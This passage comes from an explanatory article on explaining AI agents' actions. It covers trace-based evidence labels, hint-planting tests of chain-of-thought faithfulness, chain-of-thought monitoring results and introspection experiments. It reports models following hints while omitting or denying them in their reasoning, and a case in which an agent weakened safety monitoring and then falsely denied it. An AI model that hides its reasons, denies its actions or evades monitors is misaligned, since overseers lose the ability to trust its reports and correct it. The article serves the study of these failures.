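3. An ordinary program rejects proposals with invalid pointers. It then compares the agent's commitments with the evidence and labels each requirement.
4. A language model turns the resulting report into a short narrative, using only what the report contains.

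The method separates internal evidence, which comes from the agent's own text, from external evidence, which comes from its tools and surroundings. This gives eight possible labels:

| Does the agent treat the requirement as settled? | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
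| No | No | No | Genuine gap |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition |

The last four are mismatches. At the robot's junction, the camera had shown that the short corridor was clear, but the agent acted as if it hadn't, so the label would be "missed external evidence". The owner could then read in the narrative that the agent expected people in the short corridor although the camera had detected none, which is much more useful to her than "To avoid people."

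The labels allow the agent's own text to count as evidence. Suppose the agent wrote that the corridor had been clear all morning and drove in without requesting a camera report. The label would be "self grounded", which Vineis and colleagues count as a match between behaviour and evidence, even though the agent might have made the claim up.

Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 traces of agents that used tools to answer questions. For 32 of them, people wrote reference reports by hand. The score was the share of requirements, counted at every step, that a report got completely right. The method's reports averaged 0.816. When the same language model filled in the whole report at once, its reports averaged 0.061, and 74% of them scored zero. A single wrong pointer made an entry count as an error, so a report could score zero without being entirely false. The method did worst (0.644)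 on traces that contained mostly the agent's reasoning and no explicit calls to external tools.

People also rated the narratives on four criteria, including faithfulness to the trace. In 104 comparisons with summaries a language model wrote directly from the trace, the method's narratives got the higher rating 80 times and the lower rating once. Raters found most of the direct summaries reasonably complete, but gave 46% of them the lowest rating for faithfulness. The ratings don't measure whether the narratives helped anyone find a mistake or predict what an agent would do next.

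A language-model judge approved of the overall quality of 83% of the direct summaries, while people approved of 22%. Across all versions, the judge rejected only 11 of the 33 narratives that people rejected. It was a different model with a different task from the judge in the airline study, but the result is a reason to check such judges against human judgments. Chaduvula and colleagues leave this check to future work.

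### Faithful to the trace or to the computation

An explanation can match the trace perfectly and still misrepresent what happened inside the model. Suppose it reports that the camera found nobody, that the agent wrote that the corridor was probably busy, and that the robot took the long route. All of this is in the trace, but none of it explains why the model expected people. The model may have responded to the words "red floor", to the time of day, or to a general association between short corridors and crowds in its training text, and the trace would be the same in each case.

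An engineer can find out by changing only the camera report, to "grey floor, 0 people", and running entry 3 again several times. If the agent now usually takes the short corridor, the red floor made the difference. This is the same experiment as laying a grey mat, but it takes only a few seconds because the agent reads its surroundings as text.

The trace is a much better check on an agent's claims about its actions than on its claims about its reasons. ABC News reported that, in a case OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, an agent weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it. A complete trace can disprove a denial like that, but it can rarely disprove a false statement about the agent's reasons, because it doesn't record them independently of the agent's own account.

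Many researchers nevertheless treat a chain of thought as a record of the model's reasons. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which argues against this, found that 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems presented chain of thought as a way to make models interpretable.

The idea has some basis, because a model reads what it has written before it continues. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes by which a prompt *P* can influence an answer *A*, where *C* is the chain of thought:

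*P → C → A (through the written reasoning)*

*P → A (past the written reasoning)*

On this account, reasoning is faithful if the prompt influences the answer through the chain of thought. The chain of thought must then be necessary, so that altering it changes the answer, and sufficient to determine the answer. It must also be complete, so that it includes everything in the prompt that mattered.

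The engineer could test for necessity by replacing entry 3 with "The short corridor is clear". If the robot still takes the long corridor, the original sentence did not cause that choice. If it takes the short one, the original sentence helped cause the turn into the long corridor, much as a stored belief would. But the sentence would still be an incomplete explanation if the red floor had caused the robot to write it. A chain of thought can therefore help cause an action even if it leaves out other causes or says something false about the corridor.

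### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test for completeness by planting a hint, so that they know one thing that influenced the answer:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is B".
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the chain of thought acknowledges the hint in these cases.

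Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that features such as a suggested answer could change a model's answers without appearing in its reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length before answering. When the models followed a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) mentions cases in which a model wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" and used the hint anyway.

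Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and were only weakly related to model size.

Such figures depend heavily on who decides what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young's main judge was Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint. His alternative first searched for telltale words and passed only the remaining cases to a panel of three other models. One hint type, which only reordered the options, doesn't suit this comparison. For the other five, the results were:

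| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| It appears in data attached to the question | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

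Young concludes that models are least likely to acknowledge hints that exert social pressure, such as a professor's opinion. Under the alternative method, however, they acknowledged the professor hint more often than any other. The reasoning probably often mentioned the professor without clearly relying on the professor's opinion. In a companion paper, Young argues that faithfulness measured this way is not an objective property of a model.

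For example, DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in the 2025 study and 74.8% in Young's, which used more explicit hints. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports in *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (2026) that it couldn't reproduce the 2025 figure with its main judge, Claude Opus 4.8. That judge rated DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as far more faithful than the 2025 study had. When Redwood Research gave the same text to Claude 3 Opus, an older model, the result was close to 39%.

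Redwood Research tested 30 models, including recent ones such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. All 30 followed some of the hints, although Anthropic had reported that its newer models hardly used such hints any more. All 30 disclosed wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. This may be partly because a right hint can lead a model to a genuine solution, which it then writes down without citing the hint. But the gap was still 19 points after Redwood removed questions that the models could sometimes answer correctly without help.

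The GPT-5.6 models rarely acknowledged the hints they followed. But for these and many other recent models, the companies publish only a summary of the reasoning, so the hint may have appeared in the reasoning and been left out of the summary. Either way, a person who relies on the summary usually won't learn that the model followed a hint.

People often see only the final answer, which is even less informative. Using a simple word search, Young found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and 0% of its final answers. Young describes this as models suppressing what they have recognised. A more ordinary explanation is that nobody had asked the models what influenced them, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. Under either explanation, an owner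 who reads only the robot's final message learns much less than one who reads the log.

In these tests, the hint is part of the question. Agents get much of their information from tools, which seems to make them less open about using it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) compared cues in a user's message with the same cues in the result of a tool call. All 15 models were less likely to state that they were acting on a cue when it came from a tool. If the robot's map contained a note that the building's manager prefers the long corridor, the note might affect the route without appearing in the agent's reasoning.

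### Unfaithful or only incomplete?

Chains of thought can mislead even without a planted hint. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild*, asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and both answers may come from a bias towards "yes" that appears in neither argument.

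*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examines cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The reasoning behind opposite answers was 96% as similar as the reasoning behind matching ones. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed when its answer did. If nearly the same argument precedes both answers, it can't explain why the model gave one rather than the other.

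Zaman and Srivastava think that hint tests make chains of thought look worse than they are. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), they argue that any short text has to leave out most of what happens in a network, so a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They support this with experiments on three small models, whose reasoning failed the usual hint test at least 80% of the time:

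- They replaced the reasoning with three dots. In many of the settings they tried, this changed the answer in more than 20% of the cases that had failed the hint test, and in one setting it did so in 60%. The text had therefore contributed to those answers.
- They retrained the models to forget single steps of the reasoning. For one model, this changed the answer in at least half of the cases they could test.
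- They let each model answer the same question many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts for almost 90% of questions. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts hardly helped with hints hidden in data or in visual marks.

The experiments show that reasoning can matter even when it omits the hint. The last experiment offers limited reassurance because a user normally sees only one attempt. A model that mentions a hint in 13% of its attempts has about a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16, but a single attempt would usually omit it.

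An incomplete explanation is different from an unfaithful one, but it matters which cause is missing. In a hint test, the model answered A without the hint and B with it, so the hint explains why it chose B rather than A. Reasoning that omits the hint may accurately describe other influences and still not explain that choice.

### Reasoning that the task requires

A stronger defence of chains of thought is that models may need them to reach some answers. A model can use a hint such as "The answer is B" without writing anything about it, but if a hint requires several steps of calculation, the model may have to write them down to use it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025).

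METR's researchers gave three models math problems that the models couldn't solve on their own, and clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a sentence and adding 4,002. Because the answers were whole numbers instead of multiple-choice options, a correct answer almost certainly meant the model had used the clue.

METR counted a chain of thought as faithful, in a relaxed sense, if it either acknowledged the clue or showed every major step of working it out. A model could pass even if it gave a false account of where the calculation came from, as long as it wrote the calculation down. Among 21,272 runs in which the model needed written reasoning to use the clue, METR found only three that may have failed this standard. Under the strict standard, which required the model to acknowledge the clue, models were often unfaithful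 even when the clue was hard to work out.

METR also asked another model, OpenAI's o3, to decide from the reasoning alone whether a clue had been used. It detected 99.3% of the runs with a clue and raised a false alarm in 3.8% of the runs without one. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how often clues are used. If one run in a hundred used a clue, only about one alarm in five would be correct.

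The setting was also artificial. The models usually ignored the clues, so METR wrote an unusual prompt that pushed them to use the clues. The prompt may also have made them mention the clues more often.

Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, obtained similar results on 11 models without pushing them to use the hints. A simple hint named a wrong option. A complex one encoded it in a small calculation, for example by giving each letter a number and asking for the sum of two letters, modulo 4. The measure was how much more often a model chose the hinted option without disclosing the hint than it chose that option when there was no hint:

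| Hint | Smallest increase | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3 percentage points | 38 percentage points (GPT-5.5) |
| Complex | Close to zero | 5 percentage points (Qwen3-32B) |

Dhoot and Hao acknowledge that some models may have ignored the complex hints because they couldn't decode them or weren't inclined to. Models also differ in which tasks they need written reasoning for. Most needed it to multiply multi-digit numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could do this without it. As models improve, they may stop writing out steps for tasks where they now do.

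However, models also disclose hints when they don't need to. Across all combinations of model and type of complex hint, models concealed the hint in less than 30% of the cases in which they followed it, even when they could have decoded it silently. Dhoot and Hao suspect that this openness comes from training and could disappear if developers trained models against monitors that read their reasoning.

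The results make it likely that an agent's chain of thought will show the main steps of a long calculation or complicated plan. METR expects it to be much less reliable about simple influences, such as a protected characteristic that affects how a model rates a job applicant. The robot's fault is of this simple kind, because the agent can read "red floor" and expect a crowd without any intermediate steps. It could easily do so without writing anything about the floor.

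Even a chain of thought that contains the real reasoning may not show which parts of it affected the decision. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) points out that most tests evaluate a whole response rather than its individual steps, and cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. On a delivery of twenty turns, the owner would need to know which sentences in the log affected the route.

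### Can a model report its own states?

Instead of reading an agent's reasoning, its owner can ask it afterwards why it acted as it did. When the robot's agent answers "To avoid people", it may only be repeating what it wrote at the junction. Another language model that read the same log would probably give the same answer without access to the first model's internal states. The answer is introspective only if it depends on those states in some way other than through the log.

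*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets out four conditions, which it takes from the researcher Lindsey:

- Accuracy: the report correctly describes the internal state.
- Grounding: the report depends causally on that state, so changing the state would change the report.
- Internality: the influence stays inside the model. Inferring the state from text that the model has already produced doesn't count.
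- Metacognitive representation: the report comes from an internal representation of the state itself, not from the state simply spilling over into words.

To test such reports, researchers need to know what is going on inside the model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey therefore added the pattern of internal activity associated with a known concept, then asked the model about its own states. In some circumstances, models answered accurately. Lindsey also warns that what looks like introspection is often an illusion, and that the procedure puts models in a situation they don't meet in training or ordinary use.

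The strongest evidence comes from experiments that leave no clue in the text. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers fixed the first part of a conversation in advance and injected a concept while the model processed it. They stopped the injection before asking their question, so the conversation read the same with and without it. Under some prompts, the model's responses still carried information about whether a concept had been injected and which one.

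*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* likewise kept the visible text fixed while altering the model's internal states, and found evidence that the alterations affected the model's reports. This supports grounding and internality. *Latent Introspection* doesn't claim that models have a dedicated ability to monitor themselves. A simpler possibility is that the injected pattern persists and later processing uses it when the model answers.

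Reporting that a concept is present is also easier than explaining an action. To explain the robot's turn, the model would have to identify which of its active states caused it. An engineer could test this by injecting the concept of red while the agent reads a camera report of an empty corridor with a grey floor. If the injection sends the robot into the long corridor, she can ask why it went that way. An answer that mentioned red would be good evidence of introspection, because the word appears nowhere in the log. "To avoid people" would be weaker evidence, because anyone who had read the log might have guessed it.
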